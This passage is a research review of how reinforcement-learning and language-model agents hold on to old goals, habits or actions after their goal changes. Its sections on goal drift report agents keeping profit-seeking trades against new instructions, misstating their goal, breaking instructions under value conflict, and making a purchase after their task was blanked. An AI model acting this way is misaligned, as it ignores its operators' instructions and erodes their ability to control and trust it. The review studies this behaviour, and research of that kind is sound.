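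More training can help an agent adjust to changes like these. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3 agent driving a physical model car adjusted to a single change in the car's handling in about 10,000 steps. Adjusting from a simulated car to the physical one took about 40,000 steps. The experiments did not test changes to the agent's reward, but the paper suggests testing them in future work.

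*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the objective by giving simulated runners new target speeds. A version of Dreamer built to infer its current task from recent experience failed when the target speed changed every 200 steps, possibly because it needed longer to recognise the new task. The way an agent uses its memories may also slow it down. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that sampling memories evenly from the whole buffer can be a poor way to update both the model and the behaviour after a sudden change.

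The most direct recent evidence about old goals comes from agents without an explicit model. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. In most cases they then trained the agent to find a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. This produced 108 agents, 96 of which had learned two goals in turn.

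Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including some colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. They gave every object a single score based on the choices in some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

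After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even when the new goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new goal's other features, which resembles blocking in animals. For example, when the goal changes from a black ring to a red ring, the agent already values rings and has less need to learn about red.

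These results show that an old goal can survive training on a new one, but not that the old goal is hard to train away. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so the agents had no chance to learn that the old object no longer earned a reward. Training them in mazes with both objects, and rewarding only the new one, would be a better test of entrenchment. The agents also found their way to their preferred objects through mazes they had never seen, which looks more like pursuing an old goal than repeating a fixed routine.

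*EVOKE* (2026) reports a related test with text games, in which more than half of one policy's errors were actions that would have been correct for a different goal.

### Overfitting to early experience

Some agents are hard to correct even though their goal hasn't changed. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one agent collect 100 pieces of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

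Nobody would train an agent this way on purpose, but an agent also performed badly under a milder version, in which it updated its networks nine times per step instead of the usual once. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh networks, that agent quickly learned to run well, which showed that the first agent had collected the experience it needed but could not learn from it.

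Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset some or all of the agent's network at regular intervals but keep its memories. After a reset, the agent usually recovers within a few thousand steps and often then does better than before. On a set of simulated movement tasks, resets raised the typical score of one standard agent from 501 to 656. The researchers suggest that the memories act as a rough model of the world, so the agent loses its old behaviour but keeps its information about the world.

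The agent kept failing because its networks had become bad at learning. A treatment like this would work well on a habit, but the agent's early behaviour never served the goal, so it wasn't a habit in the usual sense. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and now look more at measurable faults in the network, such as units that have stopped responding and weights that have grown too large.

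When its goal changes, an agent with a damaged network might keep an outdated behaviour even with plenty of feedback, which would meet both halves of the definition of entrenchment. The experiments on early experience don't test this, because the reward stayed the same throughout.

### "Addicted" agents in Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce something like addiction in an artificial agent. They used Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Besides the ordinary seed, their version offered a "drug" that earned more points immediately but made the snake grow faster, leaving it less room to move and so fewer chances to eat later.

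The snake started with a length of 4 on a grid of 64 cells. A seed always earned 20 points and added one cell. The agents learned by Q-learning under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Points for the drug | Cells the drug adds |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 |

Behzadan and colleagues trained 20 agents in each condition. The agents whose drug had no effect scored highest and ate mostly seeds. Those with a weak or strong drug settled into worse play and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. But that difference was not significant, so they seem to have eaten whatever was available rather than strongly preferring the drug.

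The lower scores don't necessarily show addiction either. Eating seven strong drugs makes the snake 60 cells long, enough to nearly fill the grid. The game then becomes much harder, even for an agent that ate them by accident. A fairer comparison would include a drug that makes the snake grow but earns no points.

Eating the drug may also have been the correct choice for these agents. Their discount factor was 0.9, so a reward ten steps away was worth about a third of its value. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily has good reason to take 120 points now. That would be short-sighted, but it would also be what its designers had trained it to do.

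Behzadan and colleagues also worked out how large the drug's reward would have to be to guarantee addiction, using this condition:

(k − 1) / γ > number of cells − starting length

Here k is the drug's reward divided by the seed's. The paper describes the strong drug as meeting the condition, but with k at 6 and γ at 0.9, the left-hand side is only about 5.6, while the right-hand side is 60. The drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times the seed's. Agents might become addicted to a weaker drug, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

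The experiment drew on Redish's model of addiction but left out its permanent prediction error, since the drug in Snake was just a larger reward. The drug kept its value throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents would keep eating it after it stopped being worthwhile.

### Agents with habits built in

Some engineers deliberately build a habit system into their agents, usually to save time. In *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, Fard and Trappenberg (2017) gave a simulated robot arm a planner and a model-free controller. The arm used the model-free controller for its first two moves in each episode. After that, it used the planner unless the model-free controller's last prediction error had been small.

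After about 300 episodes, the model-free controller was choosing more than 80% of the moves. When the target changed from one episode to the next, the arm still reached almost every target, while a purely model-free agent's success fell by about 20%. But both controllers received the target's position as input, so the model-free controller could learn to respond to a new target without abandoning an old one. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agent can have habits without being inflexible.

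When the agents trained with one fixed target, each reached fewer than half of the targets in a part of the space they had not trained on. To succeed, the arm had to stop within 0.5 units of the target. When the target was visible only at the start, the agent with both controllers stopped about 1 unit away on average, compared with 0.4 for the pure planner. Fard and Trappenberg conclude that a better arbitrator would suppress habits in that situation.

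Two designs from 2026 add a third system to the planner and the model-free learner. It learns to approach or avoid cues, as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a sound that predicted food. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching a grid for a radio beacon. The agents learned to approach gates that gave them a clear line to the beacon and to avoid areas without GPS. An arbitrator weighted the planner and the model-free learner by their recent reliability. Agents with all three systems learned fastest, but the beacon never moved, so the simulation didn't test how quickly they could abandon a learned task.

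Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) developed the design further in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*. Their agent adds a penalty to its rewards as its battery runs low, which is a little like changing how hungry a rat is. They report that it learned faster and took safer routes than standard agents. A closer equivalent of a devaluation test would be to train the agent to visit a charging point, then start it with a full battery and see whether it still went there.

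Other designers want their agents to have habits because people do. In *Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems without Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), one of several cooperating agents earns 0.2 points whenever it repeats its last action and nothing when it doesn't. This resembles the repetition-based view of habit, except that here the repetition itself is rewarded.

In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) created virtual people who do tasks such as making dinner. Each virtual person has habits drawn from a collection of 571, and each habit has a cue and a strength. A planner proposes other actions and scores every option by how well it serves the current goal. An arbitrator then combines these scores with habit strengths as in the hybrid equation, where habit strength replaces the model-free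 value, and chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose one action has a goal value of 0.9 and no habit strength, while a habitual action has a goal value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.8. If w, the weight on goal value, is 0.7, the first action scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.38. Stress, tiredness or a heavy mental load lowers w. If w falls to 0.4, the habitual action scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.36, even though the planner still assigns the first action a higher goal value.

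Bao and colleagues asked 94 people to compare these characters with others and say which seemed more human. People chose them more often than a version without habits, and chose them over recordings of real human behaviour in 43% to 46% of comparisons. Giving more weight to the planner generally made the characters more efficient, but they were most lifelike at an intermediate weight.

The characters start with their habits instead of learning them, so the study can't show how a habit forms or whether failure would weaken it. Researchers could easily add a test in which a habit stops serving any purpose, for example by giving a character who always makes coffee in the morning a reason to give up coffee.

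## Language-model agents given a new goal

A new instruction is enough to give a language-model agent a new goal. The agent can read about the change, whereas the agents in the LoCA test had to discover it from their rewards. If it still pursues the old goal, the cause may be its context, which is the text the model receives as input, including a record of what the agent has done so far. The cause may also be the network's weights, which are set by training (and are unrelated to the weight w).

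### Does model-free training produce a model-free agent?

An agent trained with the model-free reward training described earlier can still look like a planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a standard model-free method to train a network on a version of the two-step task that rewards planning, and the network's choices came to look model-based. The signs of planning in GPT-3 mentioned earlier came from 20-round games of the two-step task in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022). *CogBench* (2024) uses the same game to score how model-based other language models are.

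These scores are as ambiguous for a network as for a person, because training over many games could easily teach the network a fixed rule that looks like planning.

Model-free learning can also arise in a network trained without reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text. The model could solve simple reward-learning problems in its context. They found activity inside the network that closely matched the prediction errors of model-free learning, and by altering this activity they showed that the model used it to work out the values of actions. The weights stayed fixed, so the learning took place entirely in the context.

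In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring how a model works from its behaviour on the two-step task. Their example is Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human decisions. Centaur reproduces the human range of scores, from purely model-free to purely model-based, but its weights don't change during the game and it has no explicit table of which option leads where. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur matches people's choices without sharing the mechanism behind them.

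The general point is sound, but the argument from fixed weights is weaker, because Demircan and colleagues found that a close relative of Centaur used prediction errors even though its weights were also fixed.

Da Pelo and colleagues also report that five ordinary language models predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur when given information about the task's rewards. But when the researchers removed the current trial's reward from that information, the two models they retested did little better than guessing. The models had apparently relied on that reward, which a person making the choice wouldn't know, so the comparison with Centaur may not be fair.

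Many recent agents write out some reasoning before they act, and reward training can shape this too. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), Hanna and Corrado worked out when model-free training would favour such reasoning. In their theory, a thought is an action that earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal state. Because each thought takes a step and delays the reward, a perfect agent would always take the right action immediately, without thinking.

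An imperfect agent may gain from thinking before it acts. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and acting now is worth at most 0.50. If a thought would lead to behaviour worth 0.60, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 after the one-step delay, so training will favour the thought. If the behaviour is worth only 0.55, thinking first is worth 0.495, which is less than acting now. In both cases, the thought can only bring out behaviour that already exists in the agent.

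In one simulation, an agent in a corridor has two internal states. Initially, it walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. Early in training, the agent learns to think before walking, by switching to the second state. With more training, it learns to walk straight to the goal from either state and stops thinking first.

In another experiment, agents learned to walk to either of two corners of a small grid, each with its own label, and were then rewarded only for visiting both in order. Agents that could output the labels as thoughts learned the new task much faster than those that couldn't. One trained agent produced the first corner's label, walked there, and then did the same for the second.

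Hanna and Corrado also found that language models were much better at adding five four-digit numbers when some working came before the answer. One model's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%. But the researchers had written the working themselves, with correct running totals, so the model had only one addition left to do. This test doesn't show whether the models would have produced such working themselves.

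This kind of thinking doesn't have to involve predicting consequences. In the grid, each thought triggered a routine that the agent had learned earlier, so written reasoning doesn't prove that an agent is planning. The corridor also suggests that an agent might become inflexible if its goal stays the same for long enough, because training can remove the thinking that would have helped it cope with a new goal, although Hanna and Corrado didn't test that.

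The evidence therefore doesn't settle how far these agents' choices are model-free. A more direct approach is to change an agent's goal and watch what it does.

### Drift under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 in the portfolio simulation described at the start. Each step covers a quarter of a year, during which the agent reads its messages, looks up companies and buys or sells shares. Some companies suit the goal of profit, and the rest suit the goal of low emissions.

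They measured drift by comparing each test run with a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but faced no pressure:

drift = share of budget in goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run − the same share in the test run

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift is 0.2. If the share goes up, the drift counts as 0. A second score, for failure to sell, is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the other goal, again compared with the baseline.

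Emails and news articles that argued for the other goal had a large effect when the instructions only stated the agent's goal. Drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents that were supposed to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those supposed to make a profit. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of it may therefore reflect a reasonable guess by the agents about what the firm wanted, since an employee who received many such emails might also wonder whether the policy had changed.

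The agents had more trouble returning to cutting emissions after a temporary profit phase, which ended once the fund reached a certain size. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters, when the record was over 90,000 tokens long.

The agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks, but it kept more of its old ones the longer it had pursued profit. In the version with added pressure, Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. In most runs, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

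### Copying the record

Arike and colleagues tested whether the profit phase caused drift simply by pushing the original instruction far back in a long text. They replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. In nearly every comparison, agents drifted much less than after a real profit phase, so distance explains little of the drift.

The agents might instead have been copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced all of each agent's replies with random strings. An agent that merely continued the pattern would produce more nonsense, never trade and get the highest possible drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and it tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most before.

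Most of these correlations were not significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Producing nonsense is also very different from pursuing profit. The experiment shows that a long pattern can cause an agent to depart from its instructions, but not that this is why agents kept their high-emission stocks.

In a third test, two of the models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. Sonnet, which had shown no drift in its purchases in 240 runs of its own, showed some after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they suggest that the record is part of the cause.

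If copying is the right explanation, the pattern resembles the repetition-based habits described earlier. But it exists only in the text of the conversation, so it does not carry over to a new conversation the way a person's habit carries over to a new setting.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with seven newer models, all from 2025. They used a score that needs no baseline run:

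drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (goal-aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

An agent with 80% of the budget in goal-aligned stocks and 20% in the others has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score describes the portfolio at a single moment, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can get back to 0.

The newer models barely drifted during 30 quarters of pressure when given a strongly worded instruction to maximise profit. Menon and colleagues then had them continue the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for ten more quarters. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the instructed goal. The continued runs all started from one record, so it is hard to know how typical the result is.

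A harder version began with a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters cutting emissions and ten more after the goal had changed to profit. A newer model then took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

This could be a case of knowledge failing to control behaviour, as when a patient knows their hands are clean but washes them anyway. Unclear instructions could produce the same result. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 mini left some of the money in the wrong stocks until the instructions said that the budget included stocks it already held, after which it did the job perfectly. But the lack of that clarification can't explain why the other agents kept their inherited stocks, because their instructions already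 included it.

### Reversing the goal

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal of agents that were continuing their own records. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the instruction at the top of its record to call for minimising emissions, without adding a message to announce the change. The agent then continued for ten more quarters, now receiving emails that argued for profit.

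The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other rather than mixing them.

Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the agents that kept the old goal missed the edit, or noticed it but gave more weight to 15 quarters of their own decisions. The success of Sonnet's thinking version suggests that the standard version had the information it needed but didn't use it, much as people in a hurry pressed a key they had practised even though they knew the new one. But reasoning was not enough in the experiments with a temporary goal, where both versions of Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on a goal they had correctly identified.

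A general tendency to obey the instruction at the top doesn't explain which models switched when that instruction was edited. When it called for profit and a user's message called for low emissions, the GPT-5 models always followed the instruction at the top, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. The Gemini models mostly followed the user. Yet the Gemini models adapted to the edited instruction, and Qwen3-235B did not.

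The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths pushed them to rank by medical need. Most newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Qwen3-235B was the main exception. A high drift score is harder to interpret here, because an agent that treats the sickest patients first may be acting on a value of its own.

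In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to violate those values. Violations tended to increase as the record grew. A longer record can therefore move an agent towards something it already favours, as well as towards something it has done before.

### Longer tasks and later models

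The models in the reversal experiment are now about a year old, so current models may not fail as Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 did. Later models stay on task for longer. *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) is a benchmark that has agents build browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of its work still served the goal. Nearly all departures from the plan also served the goal, and most were additions approved after the agent wrote the plan.

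GPT-6.1 Sol could evidently revise its plan when the task grew. That is an easier change than a reversal, because the earlier work is still useful. An agent could score perfectly on staying with its goal and still be slow to give it up.

Another test gives more reason for doubt about recent models. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could see what they had done so far and could either act or ask a question. The three text-based test environments covered household tasks, science experiments and online shopping.

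GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, acted without asking in 81% of the household responses, 37% of the science responses and 95% of the shopping responses. In the household environment, it acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious from the record, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it. When there was no obvious next step, it acted 29% of the time.

Not every such action is a mistake, since opening a safe commits the agent to very little, but buying something commits it to more. Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains when it lost track of its task. It noted that the goal was missing, inferred from its own earlier selection that grey must have been a requirement ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought the curtains.

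### Persistence learned in training

The missing-task test shows that agents can act on the record alone, but not where this tendency comes from. To find out whether training contributes, Liu and colleagues used a task-replacement test, in which they took a moment from a recorded run and swapped the task for one that made the next recorded action wrong. They checked that the new task was still achievable from that point. Suppose the original task was to buy a blue shirt, and the next recorded action was to click on blue. The new task is to buy a red one, and the page and the record stay the same. An agent that clicks on blue is repeating the recorded action even though it doesn't suit the new task.

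They ran the test on 458 such pairs of tasks at several stages of training. Because the context was identical each time, any increase in how often a model repeated the old action had to come from changes in the network. Most of the training was supervised, meaning the models learned to reproduce recorded examples of successful behaviour. One model, Qwen3-4B, was also trained with rewards. The table shows how often some of the models repeated the unsuitable action before and after training.

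| Model and type of training | Household tasks | Science experiments | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 1.4% to 21.1% | 0.5% to 10.2% | 10.0% to 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 1.4% to 12.5% | 0.5% to 2.6% | 10.0% to 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 0.6% to 14.3% | 0.6% to 6.6% | 7.4% to 12.0% |
| Ministral-8B, supervised | 6.0% to 55.0% | 2.2% to 33.1% | 4.9% to 22.9% |

Liu and colleagues gave seven models supervised training in each of the three environments, and persistence rose in 20 of the 21 cases. An untrained model may answer in the wrong format, and the researchers counted unreadable answers as not repeating the action, so part of the rise could be an artefact. But persistence also rose in 20 of 21 cases between the 20th and 800th training updates, after the models had had some practice with the format.

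After training, most models still usually avoided the old action. Qwen3-8B, trained on all three environments together, repeated it in 11% of the shopping responses and chose a correct next step in 78%. The effect was strongest in small models (4 to 8 billion parameters in the table), which are far from the best agents available.

Liu and colleagues think that training rewards models for predicting the next action without using the task description, because each action in a recorded run usually follows naturally from the previous ones. Consistent with this, the models' attention (a measure of how much they draw on each part of the text) shifted during training from the task description to the latest observation. Attention is an imperfect measure of whether a model is using the task, because later parts of the text can also carry information about it.

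The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before every action, but persistence still rose. In one case, the model restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Some of the stock-trading agents also stated their goal correctly and acted against it, but here the researchers had traced the rise in persistence to training.

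Changing the training helped more. For each example, Liu and colleagues also showed the model a similar task, and added a penalty if the recorded response had become too easy to predict under the similar task. This reduced persistence and raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. A version for reward training cut Qwen3-4B's persistence in shopping from 34.8% to 28.4%. Using randomly chosen tasks instead of similar ones gave little benefit.

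### When reward training makes an agent willing to switch

Reward training could make an agent more likely to repeat a familiar action after its goal changes, or more likely to switch. The familiar action earns most of the rewards, which should strengthen it, but switching at the right moment earns rewards too. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues tested this in November with small language models they had trained from scratch on 9 million simple games (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026).

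In a typical game, the player has to open a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

which comes to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice before switching.

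The games in the initial training came from a scripted player who switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do the same. They gave the hammer a 22% chance after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training then made them more decisive. The chance of switching fell to 10% after one failure, when switching was too early, and rose to 77% after two. For locks that changed in 30% of games, one failure is enough reason to switch, and the chance of switching after it rose from 67% to 84%.

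Reward training made the models less likely to switch when the initial games had rarely shown a player switching in time. In the 90 training runs where the scripted players switched in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, no model learned to switch. The models' small initial probability of choosing the hammer instead fell by between a quarter and a half.

The reason is how this kind of training scores attempts. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. The model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. With 10 such groups over the whole of training, a run had about a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch. With about 35 it had an even chance, and with 80 about a nine-in-ten chance.

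Group size therefore matters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of switching and winning when the lock has changed, and training consists of 102,400 attempts. In groups of four, there are 25,600 problems, of which about 1,280 have a changed lock. At least one of four attempts succeeds about 7.8% of the time, so roughly 99 groups are useful. In groups of 256, there are only 400 problems, about 20 of which have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups can be useful. In the experiment, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

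Training for longer also helped. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn, almost exactly the number that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had predicted. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test, including some where they had hardly ever tried the alternative. They seem to have learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

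These models are small, with at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also studied OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, and found that its later training had made it more likely to switch after a failure. But it couldn't play whole games reliably, so they couldn't test their prediction on it.

The game also differs from a change of goal, because the player wants to open the chest throughout and only the method of opening it stops working. If the same principle applies to goals, an agent will learn to drop an old goal only if its training includes enough cases where the goal changes and following the new one earns a reward. Training would contain no such cases if no task's goal changed partway through, however many tasks it included. That could help explain why reward training made Qwen3-4B more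 likely to repeat unsuitable actions, though neither group of researchers has tested this explanation.

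## Telling a habit from a wrong goal in an AI agent

Suppose an agent keeps buying shares for profit after its instructions change to cutting emissions. Its trades might look the same whether the cause is a strong habit, a weak model of consequences or a goal it still values. Schulz and Scheuber designed a version of outcome devaluation for AI agents that should distinguish a strong habit from a weak model of consequences. Nobody has run the test yet, so its predictions remain unconfirmed.

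### Outcome devaluation for a machine

In a hypothetical text game, pressing left when a red lamp comes on earns gold coins, and pressing right when a blue lamp comes on earns silver ones. Researchers start with two identical copies of an agent, then train one briefly and the other for much longer. They make gold worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting gold's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it. Then the red lamp comes on again, and the agent chooses without feedback. Researchers need to withhold feedback even from a language model with fixed weights, because it could learn from failures recorded in its context.

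The researchers also test whether the agent knows which key earns which coins. They then silence the cue-to-response pathway, the part of the network that links the lamp directly to the key press, and repeat the test. This is equivalent to inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, which made long-trained rats sensitive to the value of alcohol again.

Schulz and Scheuber give predictions for a strong habit and for weak goal-directed control. In a machine, weak goal-directed control means a poor internal record of which response produces which outcome. An agent could also know exactly what the left key produces and still want gold, which neither explanation covers. The table adds this possibility to their predictions, along with a further test in which the left key stops working.

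| Why the agent keeps pressing left | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each key earns | After silencing the pathway | When the left key is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists about equally after brief and long training | Poor | Still ignores gold's loss of value | Has little idea where else to get gold |
| Strong habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Stops pressing for gold | Has no reason to look for gold elsewhere |
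| Still values gold | May persist after either | Intact | Still works for gold | Looks for another source of gold |

Training length does little to identify an agent that still values gold, because a long history of earning gold could also make gold more attractive. Silencing the pathway would not stop this agent, since it presses left as part of a plan. Silencing would also fail to help an agent with weak goal-directed control, because that agent can't tell which response to hold back. The knowledge test separates these two agents. If an agent knows what the left key earns and keeps pressing it after silencing, it probably still wants the gold.

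Blocking a key is a less decisive test, because choosing gold as a goal can itself be a habit. Offering the agent gold and silver directly, with no lamp or keys, would help. An agent that takes the gold may still value it, or may never have learned that gold is now worthless, so the researchers also have to ask what it thinks gold is worth.

Asking a language model about its goal can be informative. In the stock-trading simulation, Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour. When the goal had changed without any added pressure, agents that misstated it almost always described a mixture of the old and new goals. Some may therefore have been pursuing a mixed goal rather than acting out of habit. But an agent can also read the record of its trades and infer a goal that would explain them, much as a patient may explain a compulsion afterwards.

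### What a told copy adds

An agent can solve a task this simple in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it chooses. A language model has also been trained on many descriptions of habits, including accounts of people who keep repeating a well-practised action even though they know better. It could reproduce the strong-habit pattern from those descriptions without having a habit.

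When text in the context produced the behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking language models from other developers to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a real change in the agent from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and their approximate size.

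That method doesn't work for behaviour that comes from training, because a forecaster can't read a network's weights. Schulz and Scheuber instead propose a "told copy", which is the same model before training, with the training history described in its context. In the coin game, the told copy would be told that it had earned gold by pressing left thousands of times. If it then kept pressing left for worthless gold, a description of the training would be enough to produce the behaviour. If it stopped while the trained copy persisted, the training must have had an effect that the description did not.

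An experiment on fear suggests why this comparison is useful. The psychologists Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a face by giving them a shock after it, letting them watch someone else get a shock, or telling them that the face predicted one. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it. When it appeared too briefly for that, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

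If a copy that has only read about the training stops pressing, that is still fairly weak evidence of habit in the trained copy. A small model might be unable to use the description, so researchers need to check that it can use one on another task. Reading about training may also affect a model differently from going through it, for reasons unrelated to habit. And training may have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as a stubborn gambler. Researchers can test for this by telling an untrained copy to play that character.

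These distinctions matter most to psychiatrists who want to learn about people from machines. An agent that buys the wrong shares causes the same problem for its operator even if it does so because it has read about habits. But the operator needs to know whether starting a new conversation would stop it.

### The audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or put one into a similar condition. In most of these studies, the control was the same machine without the history being tested. But no study of a machine trained on text used a forecast, or a copy that was only told about that history, to rule out extrapolation from the training text. In 13 of the 43 studies, the data favoured some explanation other than a process shared with people.

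One study reported signs of gambling addiction in chatbots that could set their own bets on a slot machine. In half of the prompt versions, the researchers told the chatbots that the machine might have hidden patterns. Reasoning that the researchers counted as an illusion of control was most prominent in those versions.

Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. In a study of disorganised speech in psychosis, neither of two theories alone matched the results. A study of depression compared symptom counts afterwards instead of working out what each theory predicted. The third, Schulz's experiment on learned helplessness, had no told copy.

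Two language models did the coding, and no human checked it. They agreed on the overall classification of 41 studies but less often on alternative explanations, so the count of 13 is less certain than the main result.

### Copies with and without control over reward

Animals that have received shocks they could not stop may later fail to escape, which is called learned helplessness. In *Prior action control causally alters language-model plasticity*, Schulz (2026) adapted the classic experiment to pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it chose between A and B twice. One copy was usually rewarded for answering B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers.

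Both copies then learned a new version of the game. Across four possible target answers, expected reward rose 4.0 percentage points more for the copies that had controlled their rewards than for their twins, and they did better in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards in the first game learned about as fast as the twins without control, so the difference seems to come from control helping rather than from its absence doing harm.

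Part of this advantage could have come from practice. The copies with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their twins. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed every answer in advance, so both copies in each pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. For one copy, the rewards always followed B and then A. For the other, they followed answers at random. The first copy again learned a new task faster, by an average of 8.7 points, and did so in all 16 pairs.

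These experiments don't test for habit, because no outcome lost its value, but they do suggest that heavy practice of one rewarded answer doesn't necessarily make a model slower to learn others. The closest case to correcting an old behaviour was learning to answer A and then B, the reverse of the practised answer. When Schulz repeated the first experiment from eight newly trained starting points, control gave an advantage of only 0.6 points on that target, which could easily be chance. Both copies had also kept practising the reverse answer in another game, so this was not a clean test of unlearning.

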